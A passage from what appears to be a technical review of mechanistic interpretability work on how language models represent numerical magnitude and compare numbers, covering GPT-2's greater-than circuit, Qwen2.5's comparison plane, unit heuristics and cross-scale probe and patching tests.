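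Even at layer 5 the effect is small, less than 3 percentage points. The direction also comes from the 26-number probe discussed earlier. That probe's fit was not unique, so a different direction might have had more effect in the late layers.

If Cacioli changed the number tokens, the patch at layer 23 may also have come too late to have an effect. Zhu and colleagues found that patching number tokens in Mistral affected sums mostly before layer 14, while patching the last token affected them mostly after layer 20.

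Zhu and colleagues found that a probe could read a number at the words that followed it, but patching those words had almost no effect. Cacioli cites their remark about values that a model has "memorized" but doesn't use as independent support for the idea that late layers store numbers without using them, but the remark is about token positions, not layers. Steering along Zhu and colleagues' probe direction worked best in layers 14 to 19 of Mistral, where it made the model's sum larger in 73% of cases. Both studies find readable values that the model doesn't appear to use, but they don't agree on a division between early and late layers.

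### Whether number frequency causes the spacing

The evidence for the efficient-coding explanation is correlational. The models have roughly logarithmic spacing, and small numbers are more common in text, but Cacioli didn't train a model on text with different frequencies. The control with 26 nouns of similar probability is evidence against a general effect of word frequency, because the distances between the nouns correlated much more strongly with meaning (0.41 to 0.66) than with frequency (0.04 to 0.17). But nouns don't lie on one scale, so the control can't show whether frequency determines the spacing of items on a scale.

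In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how training data affects periodic features in number embeddings, rather than the representation of size. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text, altering the numbers in some versions. They looked for Fourier spikes, which appear when number embeddings vary strongly with a particular period, such as 10. When they replaced every number with a random draw from the overall frequency distribution, the spikes remained almost unchanged. However, a linear classifier's score for reading the last digit from the embeddings fell from 85 to about 0, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

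A visible pattern can therefore exist without being usable. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with an embedding that has one term for the last digit and one for the rest of the number:

e(n) = A × (last digit) + B × (remaining digits)

If A is 1 and B is 0.01, numbers with the same last digit form clear groups. If B is also 1, the groups overlap, and 19, 28 and 37 are all at position 10. The average position still varies with the last digit, so the spike at period 10 remains.

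The usable structure came from context, both from the numbers' relation to the surrounding text and from their relations to each other. When the researchers swapped the numbers between passages, so that each passage kept a realistic sequence of numbers but lost their connection with the surrounding words, the score was 29. When they limited each training sequence to one number, the score was 45.

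These experiments don't test logarithmic spacing, but similar ones could. Researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on text where large numbers are as common as small ones, then compare how the models space numbers and how well they judge size. If frequency alone produced the spacing, that might explain why the clearest layout in Cacioli's study had so little effect on behaviour.

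### Ratio effects without a logarithmic code

A ratio effect can arise in a model that has never trained on natural text. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a model with 300 million parameters entirely on artificial sequences from randomly generated programs. They then gave it examples of three-digit comparisons in its prompt, without changing its weights. After 8,192 examples, it chose the larger number 97% of the time when one was half the other, but only 68% of the time when the ratio was 14 to 15. The frequency of numbers in human writing therefore can't have caused the effect in this model.

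The result doesn't establish a logarithmic code either, since Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich didn't examine the model's activations. A model could get similar scores with a much simpler strategy, comparing only the first digits and guessing when they are the same. When one three-digit number is twice another, their first digits always differ, so the model would be right every time. At a ratio of 14 to 15, the first digits differ for about 35% of pairs if every possible smaller number is equally likely. Guessing on the rest would give an overall accuracy of about 68%.

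Ordinary language models don't always show a ratio effect with numerals. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B pairs of numbers that differed in only one digit. The model was wrong on 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% that differed in the tens and 8% that differed in the hundreds. Weber's law predicts the most errors for the units and the fewest for the hundreds, because a difference in the hundreds usually produces a much larger ratio.

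Pairs with nearly equal ratios could show whether a model relies on logarithmic size or first digits to compare numbers. The ratio of 290 to 310 is almost the same as that of 310 to 331, but only the first pair has different first digits. A model that relies on logarithmic size should do about equally well on both pairs, while one that relies on first digits should do much better on 290 and 310.

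## How a model works out which of two numbers is larger

Even if a model represents numbers in order, it needs further steps to decide whether 47 is larger than 38. The two numbers are at different token positions, so the model has to bring them together, compare them and turn the result into an answer. Researchers have traced these steps in most detail in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2

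Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 splits 1732 into the tokens "17" and "32", so it can complete the end year with a single two-digit token, and any such token above 32 is sensible. They scored each prompt by the total probability of the valid end years minus that of the invalid ones. The model averaged 81.7% on a scale from −100% to 100%.

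They searched for the responsible components with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what a component sends along one route through the model. They took the replacement activations from the same sentence with the last two digits of the start year changed to 01. With this replacement, a component that normally makes years after 32 more likely does so for every year after 01, including wrong ones such as 15.

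The search found seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11, the last four layers in the model. At the end of the prompt, the heads attend to "32" and write a vector that promotes "32" itself. The MLPs turn this into a preference for later years. The layer 8 MLP affects the output mainly through the later MLPs. Those in layers 9 and 10 promote years above 32, and the one in layer 11 promotes roughly the first 50 years after the start, which makes the model less likely to predict an implausibly long war.

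When this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, the score was still 72.7%. When the inputs were swapped, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning that GPT-2 gave invalid years more probability than valid ones. On these prompts, the circuit is therefore necessary for the behaviour and sufficient for most of it.

No single neuron in these MLPs can compute "greater than". A neuron's effect on the score of an end year is a product:

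contribution of neuron i = aᵢ(start year) × wᵢ(end year)

Here aᵢ is how active the neuron is, and wᵢ is how strongly its fixed output vector promotes each end year. A different start year makes the neuron's whole pattern stronger or weaker but can't move the cutoff from 32 to 57, which takes a sum of neurons. For example, if neuron k is active whenever the start year is at least k, and lowers the score of end year k alone, then a start year of 32, as in 1732, makes neurons 1 to 32 lower the scores of those years and leaves 33 onwards unchanged. GPT-2's neurons are less tidy, but the ten most important ones in layer 10 together produce a rough cutoff.

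The start years also form an orderly curve in the input to these MLPs, so the model might be comparing positions along it. Hanna and colleagues say they struggled to prove this. Removing the dimensions that contained the curve barely changed performance, and removing all linearly readable information about the start year from the heads' output lowered the score only to 64.7%. The neurons could also work as a lookup table, with each one responding to a memorised set of start years.

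The circuit also works on other prompts, recovering 98.8% of GPT-2's performance on those of the form "started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% on price ranges. But GPT-2 also uses the circuit on some prompts where a higher number is wrong. When the prompt gives 1732 as the year the war ended and leaves the start year to be filled in, the model still predicts later years. On "1732 is smaller than 17", a higher number would be correct, but GPT-2 uses other components and repeats "32". The circuit seems to continue certain kinds of text with a higher number, which is a narrower ability than judging which of two numbers is greater.

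### Later work on the same task

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found a similar process in a larger GPT-2, where attention heads fetch the start year and the MLPs of layers 17 to 23 do most of the comparison. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B all choose a valid year 99.6% of the time. It also lists heads in each model that attend to the start year, although attention alone doesn't show that a model relies on them.

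*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, applies cross-layer transcoders to GPT-2 small. The researchers traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then examined how the most influential features responded to other start years. Several features promoted large numbers, as expected. One of the strongest favoured endings above 60 almost regardless of the start year, which helps when the start year is 1711 but not when it is 1790. Other features responded to very few start years. One contributed only for 1706 to 1714 and another only for 1711, which looks more like a lookup than a comparison.

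Another influential feature promoted even years after odd ones. In ordinary text, it was most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposition, but it has no obvious role in choosing a later year. The researchers selected all these features using one prompt and didn't intervene on them, so some may be incidental. A feature's effect on the scores also often didn't match the text that activated it. The results support the idea that the computation is spread over many partial rules, but they don't show which of those rules GPT-2 needs.

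### How Qwen compares two numbers

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* whether a model uses the geometry of its number representations to compare numbers, a question the GPT-2 study had left open. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct one worked example, "The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12", followed by the same sentence with two new numbers and no answer. Qwen was correct on every pair of different two-digit numbers, in either order.

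Call the first number y₁ and the second y₂. The algorithm that the researchers propose has five steps:

1. By layer 13, the activation at the first number has a component along a direction u that increases with y₁.
2. In layer 14, one attention head (number 14) attends from the second number to the first. It copies the size of y₁ to the second number's position, but writes it along a different direction, v₁.
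3. The size of y₂ is already there, along a direction v₂. The residual stream adds the two:

   x = v₁·f₁(y₁) + v₂·f₂(y₂)

4. Neurons in the MLP of layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges.
5. Neurons in the MLP of layer 15 combine these local results and write the outcome along a single direction.

The change of direction in the second step lets the model distinguish which number came first. If both numbers lay along the same direction v, with the same function f, their sum would be v·[f(y₁) + f(y₂)], which is identical for (60, 10) and (10, 60). In Qwen, v₁ and v₂ are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.08, while u and v₂ are much more closely aligned, so the head evidently moves the first number to a direction that overlaps less with the second number's.

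If each number has its own direction, every pair of numbers is a point on a plane. If f₁ and f₂ are the same increasing function, y₁ is greater than y₂ exactly when the point's first coordinate exceeds its second, so a diagonal line separates the two answers. The spacing can be linear or logarithmic, because only the order matters. A straight line also separates the points obtained from the model's actual activations. When the researchers moved an activation around this plane, the probability that Qwen chose the first number changed roughly as expected from the line.

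Qwen nevertheless takes two steps to get the answer from this line. Each neuron in its MLPs multiplies two weighted sums of the input, one of which acts as a gate, keeping the output near zero over part of the plane. Some layer-14 neurons therefore respond only when the numbers fall in a certain range, and others compare the two numbers only within such a range. In layer 15, some neurons are positive whenever y₂ is greater and negative otherwise, over the whole range tested. One possible reason for the two steps is that a single weighted sum would give a much weaker signal for 51 and 49 than for 90 and 10, while the model needs an equally clear decision for both.

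To find the neurons involved, Hindupur and colleagues estimated the influence of all 37,888 neurons in the two MLPs. Twelve, six in each layer, ranked in the top 20 both when the first number changed and when the second did. When they patched the plane while holding these 12 neurons at their original values, the patch was significantly less effective, which means that much of the patch's effect on the answer passes through these neurons.

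### A position instead of a value

Patching shows that, at the end of this process, Qwen has stored the position of the larger number rather than the number itself. Suppose the source prompt contains 60 and 10, and the base prompt contains 3 and 10. A successful patch of the first number's size makes Qwen treat the first number as the larger one. If the activations stored the larger number itself, the answer should be 60. Qwen instead answers 3, which is not the maximum of either pair, because it takes the digits of its answer from the first position in the base prompt.

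A related result shows that Qwen represents a number's size partly separately from its digits. Qwen reads numbers one digit at a time. When the researchers replaced the entire layer-13 activation at the last digit of 33 in (55, 33) with the activation at the last digit of 70 in (55, 70), the model answered 30, combining the first digit of 33 with the last digit of 70. Patching only v₂ usually avoids this mixture because it transfers the number's size and leaves the rest of the activation in place.

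The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on 400 held-out examples. A trial counts as a success if the first digit of the answer is the one the hypothesis predicts.

| What they patched | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation at the first number, layer 13 | 7.2% | Not tested |
| u at the first number, layer 13 | 94.0% | Not tested |
| v₁ in the output of head 14 | 46.0% | 0% |
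| v₂ at the second number, layer 13 | 0% | 79.0% |
| Plane of v₁ and v₂, layer 14 | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| Whole activation at the second number, after layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| Comparison direction, after layer 15 | 100% | 65.5% |

The strongest evidence is that patching the plane works almost as well as replacing the whole activation, even though the plane has only two dimensions out of 3,584. Patching v₁ succeeded more often in the combined layer-14 activation (71%) than in the output of head 14 alone, so other components probably help to carry the first number.

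The evidence for u is harder to interpret. Replacing the whole activation at the first number, including its component along u, almost never had the intended effect, while replacing only that component nearly always did. Something else in the activation must counteract u when both change together. The researchers found u with distributed alignment search (DAS), which searches for a direction whose replacement has the intended effect, so u might be effective partly because replacing it alone creates a mismatch that ordinary prompts don't produce. There is some evidence that u is not purely an artefact, since a second search found nearly the same direction (cosine 0.99) and the component along u increases with the number. This problem doesn't affect v₂, which is the main axis of variation in the activations and was found without using the model's answers.

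The comparison direction in layer 15 also transfers imperfectly. The researchers fitted it on examples where the first number changed. It worked on every new example of that kind, but on only about two-thirds of examples where the second number changed. If a single direction contained the whole result, it should work about equally well in both cases.

### Three numbers, and the limits of the tests

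With three numbers, Qwen appears to compute, at each number after the first, a flag for whether that number is the largest so far. For 20, 70 and 40, the flag would be on at 70 and off at 40. At the third number, attention heads bring in the sizes of the first two, and the activation becomes the sum v₁·f₁(y₁) + v₂·f₂(y₂) + v₃·f₃(y₃). Layer-14 neurons again compare the numbers within limited ranges, and a direction in layer 15 represents this flag.

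At the last token before the answer, a head in layer 20 attends to the position of the largest number. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model may search for the last position whose flag is on, but they haven't shown how the head does this. The evidence from comparisons of three numbers is also weaker, because interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) gave too little signal and they had to measure how far each patch shifted the scores of the candidate answers instead.

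These findings come from one model, Qwen, and essentially one form of prompt. The patching experiments on pairs used two-digit numbers that differed by more than 10, so comparing only the tens digits would have given the right answer for every pair. Qwen must do more than that, since it also answers correctly for 47 and 48, but the interventions don't show that the same plane determines the answer for such close pairs. The researchers used three-digit numbers only to study how the model represents individual numbers.

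The form of the prompt can greatly affect accuracy. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The model was always wrong in its official chat format and always right when the question followed "Q:". Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, likewise found that accuracy on quantities with units varied with the wording. Hindupur and colleagues claim only that the directions are sufficient to change the answer, so Qwen may also reach the same result in other ways.

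### A straight line through a curve

The number activations in Qwen lie on a curve, even though the comparison seems to use one direction. These findings are compatible, as a simplified version of the helix described earlier shows. Suppose that a number y has the activation

h(y) = (f(y), cos(2πy/10), sin(2πy/10))

where f increases with y. A component that reads only the first coordinate gets f(y), and for that component the numbers lie on a line. Another component could read the other two coordinates to obtain the last digit. The curve describes everything the activation contains, while the line describes what one computation takes from it. This works whenever the curve keeps advancing in some direction. It would fail for a closed circle, such as the days of the week, because any straight reading rises on one side of the circle and falls on the other.

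Patching v₂ or the plane is a direct test of whether the comparison needs the activation to lie on the curve. These patches change only part of the activation, which generally moves it off the curve, so they should usually fail if the comparison needs it there.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the curve does matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has to decide where to break lines in text of a fixed width, so it has to count the characters in the current line and compare that count with the width. A linear probe could read the count with an R² of 0.985, but the average activations for different counts formed a twisting curve in about six dimensions.

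Certain attention heads rotate this curve to align it with a similar curve for line width. In two dimensions, with counts and widths as angles θ on a circle, the match that determines a head's attention is

cos(θ(count) − θ(width) + δ)

A head's attention score is highest when the character count is a certain distance, set by the offset δ, below the line width. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the characters remaining. If the count and width were each represented in one dimension, the head could only multiply them, and the product does not peak at a particular difference. A count of 45 with a width of 50 would give 2,250, and 145 with 150 would give 21,750, although both leave five characters.

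Haiku's last step resembles Qwen's. The number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. The contrast between the two models may therefore come from the task. A curve that the model can rotate helps it estimate a particular difference, but deciding which of two amounts is larger requires only their order. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) also found linear subspaces that affect comparisons between numerical properties of things.

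### "Greater" or "second item wins"

The direction that Qwen computes in layer 15 could mean that the second number is greater, or that the second number is the answer. Every prompt asked for the maximum, so the two always agreed. Asking for the minimum would separate them:

| Question | Numbers | Second is greater | Second is the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 12, 61 | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum | 99, 61 | No | No |
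| Minimum | 12, 61 | Yes | No |
| Minimum | 99, 61 | No | Yes |

A researcher could first check whether the activation's projection on the direction follows the third column or the fourth. Two patches would then test how the model uses the direction. Both use a base prompt whose task is to give the minimum of 12 and 61, so the normal answer is 12.

- The first source asks for the maximum of 99 and 61. If the direction means "second is greater", the patch switches it off, the model treats the second number as the smaller one, and the answer becomes 61. If it means "second is the answer", the direction is off in both prompts and the answer stays 12.
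- The second source asks for the maximum of 12 and 61. Now the predictions reverse, with 12 for "second is greater" and 61 for "second is the answer".

If neither patch changes the answer, Qwen probably doesn't use this direction to find a minimum, which would make the direction specific to finding a maximum.

Another test is to put the question after the numbers. In the original prompts, the word "maximum" comes before the numbers, so the model has already processed the question when it reaches the second number. In "Of 12 and 61, the smaller is", the question comes later, so at "61" the direction could encode which number is greater but not which one the prompt will ask for. If the same direction still separated the pairs at that position, and patching it changed the answers to both "larger" and "smaller" prompts, that would be strong evidence that it encodes a comparison of size.

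## Whether one representation of magnitude serves every scale

The direction that Qwen uses to compare two numbers might play no part in deciding which of two people is taller, or whether "scorching" is hotter than "warm". According to the shared-magnitude hypothesis, a model has one internal code for how much of something there is, and uses it for all of these. To see how this differs from its rivals, suppose that an item with magnitude m on some scale has the activation

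h = c + g(m)u + e

where c is what all items on that scale have in common, such as the topic or the notation, u is a direction of length 1, g is a function that increases with m, and e is everything else. There are three main possibilities:

- With a common code, u is the same for every scale, so a high price and a great height both lie far along it.
- With parallel codes, each scale has its own u, but items have the same arrangement along each one. Heights and prices might both have logarithmic spacing in separate parts of the activation.
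- With specific rules, no single direction covers a whole scale. The model combines many narrow rules, such as "more digits means more" or "kilometres are longer than metres".

Mixtures are possible too, since the directions for two scales can overlap without being the same.

### Walsh's theory and its critics

The idea of a common code comes from psychology. In 2003, the neuroscientist Vincent Walsh proposed A Theory of Magnitude (ATOM). According to *Compatibility between Physical Stimulus Size and Left-right Responses*, the theory holds that the human brain uses one metric for time, space, number and other magnitudes because controlling an action requires combining them. Someone catching a ball, for instance, has to relate its distance to the time it will take to arrive. The theory predicts that "more" in one domain goes with "more" in another, so a large number might make a time interval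 seem longer.

*A common metric magnitude system for the perception and production of numerosity* lists evidence for the theory. Areas along the right intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the back of the brain, are involved in judging number, length and duration, and babies perform similarly when telling apart numbers, surface areas and durations. *Gradient Organization of Space, Time, and Numbers in the Brain* cites further studies in which these judgments activate overlapping regions. But this overlap doesn't show that the same neurons represent each magnitude in the same way. Similarly, two directions in the same layer of a language model can be unrelated.

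Van Opstal and Verguts (2013), in *Is there a generalized magnitude system in the brain?*, object that a common metric needs a scale factor. It isn't clear how loud a tone has to be to equal a duration of two seconds or the digit 7. They argue that a computational model can explain the findings used to support ATOM in another way, and that other evidence favours distinct mechanisms.

*Independent adaptation mechanisms for numerosity and size perception* provides evidence against a shared mechanism for perceiving the number of objects and their size. Adaptation is a shift in perception after long exposure to a stimulus. If number and size shared a mechanism, adapting to one should affect judgments of the other, but the study finds that the two adapt independently. It also notes that magnitudes are correlated in everyday life. For example, the slowest queue in a shop is usually also the longest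 and has the most people. People could learn to associate these quantities without having a common code for them.

Other results suggest partial sharing. *Dissociations and interactions between time, numerosity and space processing* describes a patient who was severely impaired at judging time but processed number and space normally. Numbers still influenced his perception of time, which would be surprising if the systems were fully independent. Lambrechts, Walsh and van Wassenhove (2013), in *Evidence Accumulation in the Magnitude System*, note that the influence between domains is often one-sided, with space and number affecting judgments of duration but duration having little effect on judgments of either. A fully common code would more naturally produce effects in both directions.

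### What each hypothesis predicts

In a language model, researchers can test for a common code by training a probe on one scale and applying it to another. Suppose that a probe with weights w and constant b has learned to predict height. Applied to a price, and leaving out e, it gives

ŷ = (w · c + b) + g(m)(w · u)

where c and u now belong to the price scale. If heights and prices share u, the prediction rises with price. If their directions are perpendicular and the probe reads only the height direction, w · u is zero and every price gets the same prediction.

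The term in the first brackets can shift all the predictions up or down, so R² may be low, or even negative, when the probe has put every price in the right order. A correlation avoids this problem but can exaggerate how much two scales share. Suppose that the height and price directions have a cosine of 0.2, the magnitudes have a standard deviation of 1, and noise in the probe's output has a standard deviation of 0.05. The correlation between prediction and price is then

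0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.97

even though the directions are nearly perpendicular. The slope of the predictions, 0.2 instead of 1, shows the small overlap. A good transfer test should therefore report both the correlation and the slope.

A probe trained on two scales can read magnitude from both even if the model represents them separately, so its success doesn't show that a probe would transfer from one scale to the other. Suppose the model stores a height as (m, 0) and a price as (0, m). A probe trained on both can recover m with the weights (1, 1), but one trained only on heights could have the weights (1, 0), which give zero for every price.

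Patching can test whether the model uses a common code. A researcher copies the component along the height direction from a prompt about a tall person into a prompt about a cheap item. With a common code, the model should treat the item as expensive. With parallel codes, the patch should have no effect unless the researcher first converts the component to the price direction. In the toy example, the conversion is a matrix that swaps the two entries. If the codes have the same shape, a matrix fitted to some items should also work for others.

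| Test | Common code | Parallel codes | Specific rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a height probe to prices | Orders the prices | Doesn't order them | Orders them only where a height cue also applies |
| Convert prices with a fitted matrix, then apply the height probe | Orders new prices, but the matrix is unnecessary | Orders new prices | Often fails on new prices |
| Patch a height component into a price prompt | Changes the answer | Works only after conversion | Changes only some kinds of answer |
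| Compare distances within each scale | Similar pattern | Similar pattern | No general prediction |

Comparing distances between activations can't show whether scales share one code or have separate codes with the same layout. Cacioli found similar logarithmic layouts for numbers, durations and physical distances, which fits either possibility. The activations also grouped phrases by unit, which is a separate problem. If patching activations from one scale into another fails, the failure is informative only if the same method works within each scale.

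### Decimals and scientific notation

Two notations for the same number should be an easy case for a shared representation. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" They trained linear probes at the last token of each number to predict the number's logarithm. In Mistral 7B, a single probe for both notations reached an R² above 0.998, with a median error of about 2.3% of the number.

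This shows that the activations encode the size of numbers in both notations, but it doesn't establish a common code, because the researchers trained the probe on both. In a better test, which they report in a footnote, a probe trained on ordinary decimals had an R² of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and the reverse test gave 0.34. Since R² can't exceed the square of the correlation between predicted and true values, the correlations were at least about 0.75 and 0.58 in absolute value. The probes evidently recover some information about order across notations, but much less than within one notation.

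The drop doesn't prove that the codes are separate, either. Suppose that a decimal is stored as (m, m) and a number in scientific notation as (m, x), where x is unrelated to m. The first entry is a common code, but a probe trained on decimals could use the weights (½, ½), so x would add noise when the probe is applied to scientific notation. Yuchi and colleagues give a similar explanation. Each of their probes was trained on only one kind of text, so many sets of weights would have fitted it equally well. They also chose the best layer separately for each probe, and the best layer for decimals may be too early for scientific notation, which is decoded best near the top of the model.

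Yuchi and colleagues regard it as a limitation that all the synthetic questions used the same wording. When they trained and tested probes on numbers in scientific papers, the median error in Mistral 7B rose to 19% and R² fell to 0.51. They suggest that numbers with different roles in a text may occupy different subspaces, which would be evidence against a single code even for ordinary numerals.

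The table compares the models' own answers about which number is larger with the predictions of a linear probe trained on activations at the last token of the prompt. The models' answers were much less accurate than the probe's.

| Model | Model's answers | Classifier | Answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% |
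| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% |

The comparison favours the classifier because it learned from many labelled examples, while each model had only one example in its prompt. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B copied that example superficially and nearly always chose the second number. Fine-tuning gave the models comparable training and removed most of the gap. Adding the classifier's error to the training objective raised average accuracy from 91.6% to 94.8%, though it slightly lowered Llama 3.1's score.

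The classifier could also succeed even if the model had not compared the numbers. If the last token contains both sizes along separate directions, a linear classifier can subtract one from the other. In four of the seven models, the classifier remained accurate for close numbers while predictions of their ratio did not, which suggests that these models do compute a comparison. The other three models did not show this pattern.

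Yuchi and colleagues found that the models compared two numbers with 100% accuracy when both were in the same notation, but with only 50% to 70% accuracy when the notations differed. If the models used a common code for magnitude, the difference in notation should matter little. The drop suggests that they mostly rely on procedures specific to each notation, even if a common code is also present.

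### Quantities with units

A comparison between 110 cm and 1.2 m requires a model to combine each number with its unit. Sasaki and colleagues studied this in seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using metric and imperial units of length and mass. If r is the number and s is the size of the unit in metres, the correct answer depends on the sign of

log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

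For 110 cm and 1.2 m, in base 10, the numbers contribute 1.96 and the units contribute −2. The total is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. A model can group the four terms in two ways:

- Convert, then compare: (log r₁ + log s₁) − (log r₂ + log s₂)
- Compare, then combine: (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

Both methods give the same total, but only the conversion method produces each object's length on a common scale, where 1.8 m and 180 cm would have the same value.

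The models were usually right when the quantities were far apart and much less accurate when they were close. To find out why, Sasaki and colleagues measured how strongly each model preferred one answer over the other, then fitted linear formulas, which they call surrogate models, to predict this preference from different sets of cues. The table shows the formulas' R² on new examples for Qwen3-4B-Base and metric lengths. In "close pairs," the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

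| Cues | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact log ratio of the two quantities | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Each quantity on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact number difference and unit difference | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Signs of the number difference and unit difference | 0.817 | 0.763 |

Sasaki and colleagues conclude that a collection of heuristics explains the models' behaviour better than exact conversion does. The improvement comes almost entirely from using signs instead of exact values. With exact values, separating numbers from units was hardly better than using a common scale.

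The low scores for the common scale are weak evidence against conversion. Suppose a model converted units perfectly and its preferences were always equally strong, +1 for one answer and −1 for the other. If the log ratios were spread evenly from −6 to 6, the best straight line through these preferences would have an R² of 0.75 overall but only about 0.05 for the close pairs, where the line predicts values near 0 but the preferences are still +1 or −1. This is similar to what the researchers found.

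The success of the signs is better evidence that the models use heuristics. When two close quantities have different units, the one with the larger number must have the smaller unit. The signs then show only which quantity has the larger unit, which is almost no help in telling which quantity is greater. A model that converted the units exactly wouldn't follow this cue. Some of the fit could come from pairs with the same unit, where the sign of the number difference gives the right answer, but the errors on close pairs also suggest that the models often fail to combine number and unit accurately.

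Sasaki and colleagues then used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for subspaces that the model uses. They patched the number difference from one prompt and the unit difference from another. At every layer they report, patching these differences at the last token of the second unit changed the answer as predicted more often than patching the quantities on a common scale. Patching the common-scale quantities still worked better than chance, so the model may represent them to some extent.

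The predicted answer in this experiment came from the exact sum of the two differences, so the result supports the "compare, then combine" method but not the claim that the model uses only coarse rules. The patches covered 512 dimensions for each difference, far more than the two-dimensional plane found for numbers in Qwen2.5, although smaller subspaces gave the same pattern. If Qwen3 mostly compares before combining, it has little need to represent 1.8 m and 180 cm as the same.

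### Birth years, populations and latitudes

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, come closest to directly testing whether different scales share a representation. They asked models for facts such as a person's year of birth or a town's population, elevation or latitude. For each property, they applied partial least squares to the model's activations for 1,000 well-known people or places to find directions that vary with its answer. In Llama 2 13B, these directions predicted held-out answers with an R² of at least 0.79 for five of the six main properties, but only 0.43 for elevation.

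Moving an activation along such a direction changed the model's answer. As the researchers added more of the birth-year direction to the activations for the philosopher Karl Popper, the answer rose from the correct 1902 to 1929, 1957 and 1968. They scored each direction by the rank correlation between the amount they added and the number in the answer, so a score of 1 means the number never fell as they added more.

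They then used each direction while asking about the other properties. For example, they added the birth-year direction when the question was about population. The table shows the average correlations.

| Model | Intended property | Other properties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

In the smaller model, a direction for one property affected the other properties almost as consistently as its own. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that this model uses a generic small-to-large subspace for different properties, while the larger model combines a generic subspace with more specific ones. They present this as a hypothesis that needs further testing.

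One problem is that many properties are correlated in reality. People born later usually die later, so a birth-year direction should affect the year of death, and in the 13-billion-parameter model it did (0.68). But some real correlations are negative. Heinzerling and Inui note that higher places tend to have smaller populations. If the model had learned this, raising a town's elevation should lower its population, whereas a generic code should raise both. The correlations measured in the smaller model varied by only about 0.11 around their average of 0.53, so probably few, if any, were negative. Unless the researchers averaged absolute values, this favours a generic code over learned correlations.

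The scores also don't measure the size of an effect. The correlation would be 1 whether each step raised a town's population by ten people or doubled it. A small overlap between directions could therefore produce high scores, as in the earlier example with a cosine of 0.2.

The generic part might also be unrelated to the properties. All the questions asked for a number, so the directions could just make the model write a larger one. Moving along the population direction changed the answer for the German town of Zittau from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then to 7.5 billion. The researchers think the model may produce these figures because they are common in text as the populations of China and the Earth. This looks more like a push towards large numerals than a revised estimate of the town's size.

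Yes-or-no questions would avoid this problem. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* used them to ask Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B whether one person was born before another. The researchers also tested years of death and the latitudes of places in Llama. They fitted a separate subspace to each property, then added the subspace's main direction to the model's activations at the second name. For birth and death years, this changed Llama's answer far more often than adding a random direction did. For latitude, the difference was smaller, and the model's accuracy was only 56% before the intervention.

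The study counts any changed answer as an effect, whether or not it changed as intended. It also didn't test whether the birth-year direction affects questions about latitude, so it provides no evidence that the properties share a direction. Birth and death years would be a poor test because both are dates and closely related, and population would be more useful. If adding the birth-year direction made the model treat a town as the larger of two, a tendency to write bigger numbers couldn't explain the change.

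### The same numbers in different tasks

Even a single set of numbers may not have one representation. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put the numbers 1 to 9 into sentences about quantities, comparisons, arithmetic, order, and properties such as being odd or prime. They compared the activations for each task in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 7B and a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics. Most of their results come from a layer three-quarters of the way through the model.

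Researchers rotated, shifted and rescaled the numbers from one task to match those from another. The average mismatch was about 0.010, where 0 is a perfect match, and it rose to between 0.077 and 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. The numbers therefore have a similar arrangement across tasks.

To test whether they also occupy the same part of the activation space, Hu and colleagues took the main directions of variation in task A and measured how much of the variation in task B lay along them:

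overlap = (variance of B along A's main directions) / (total variance of B)

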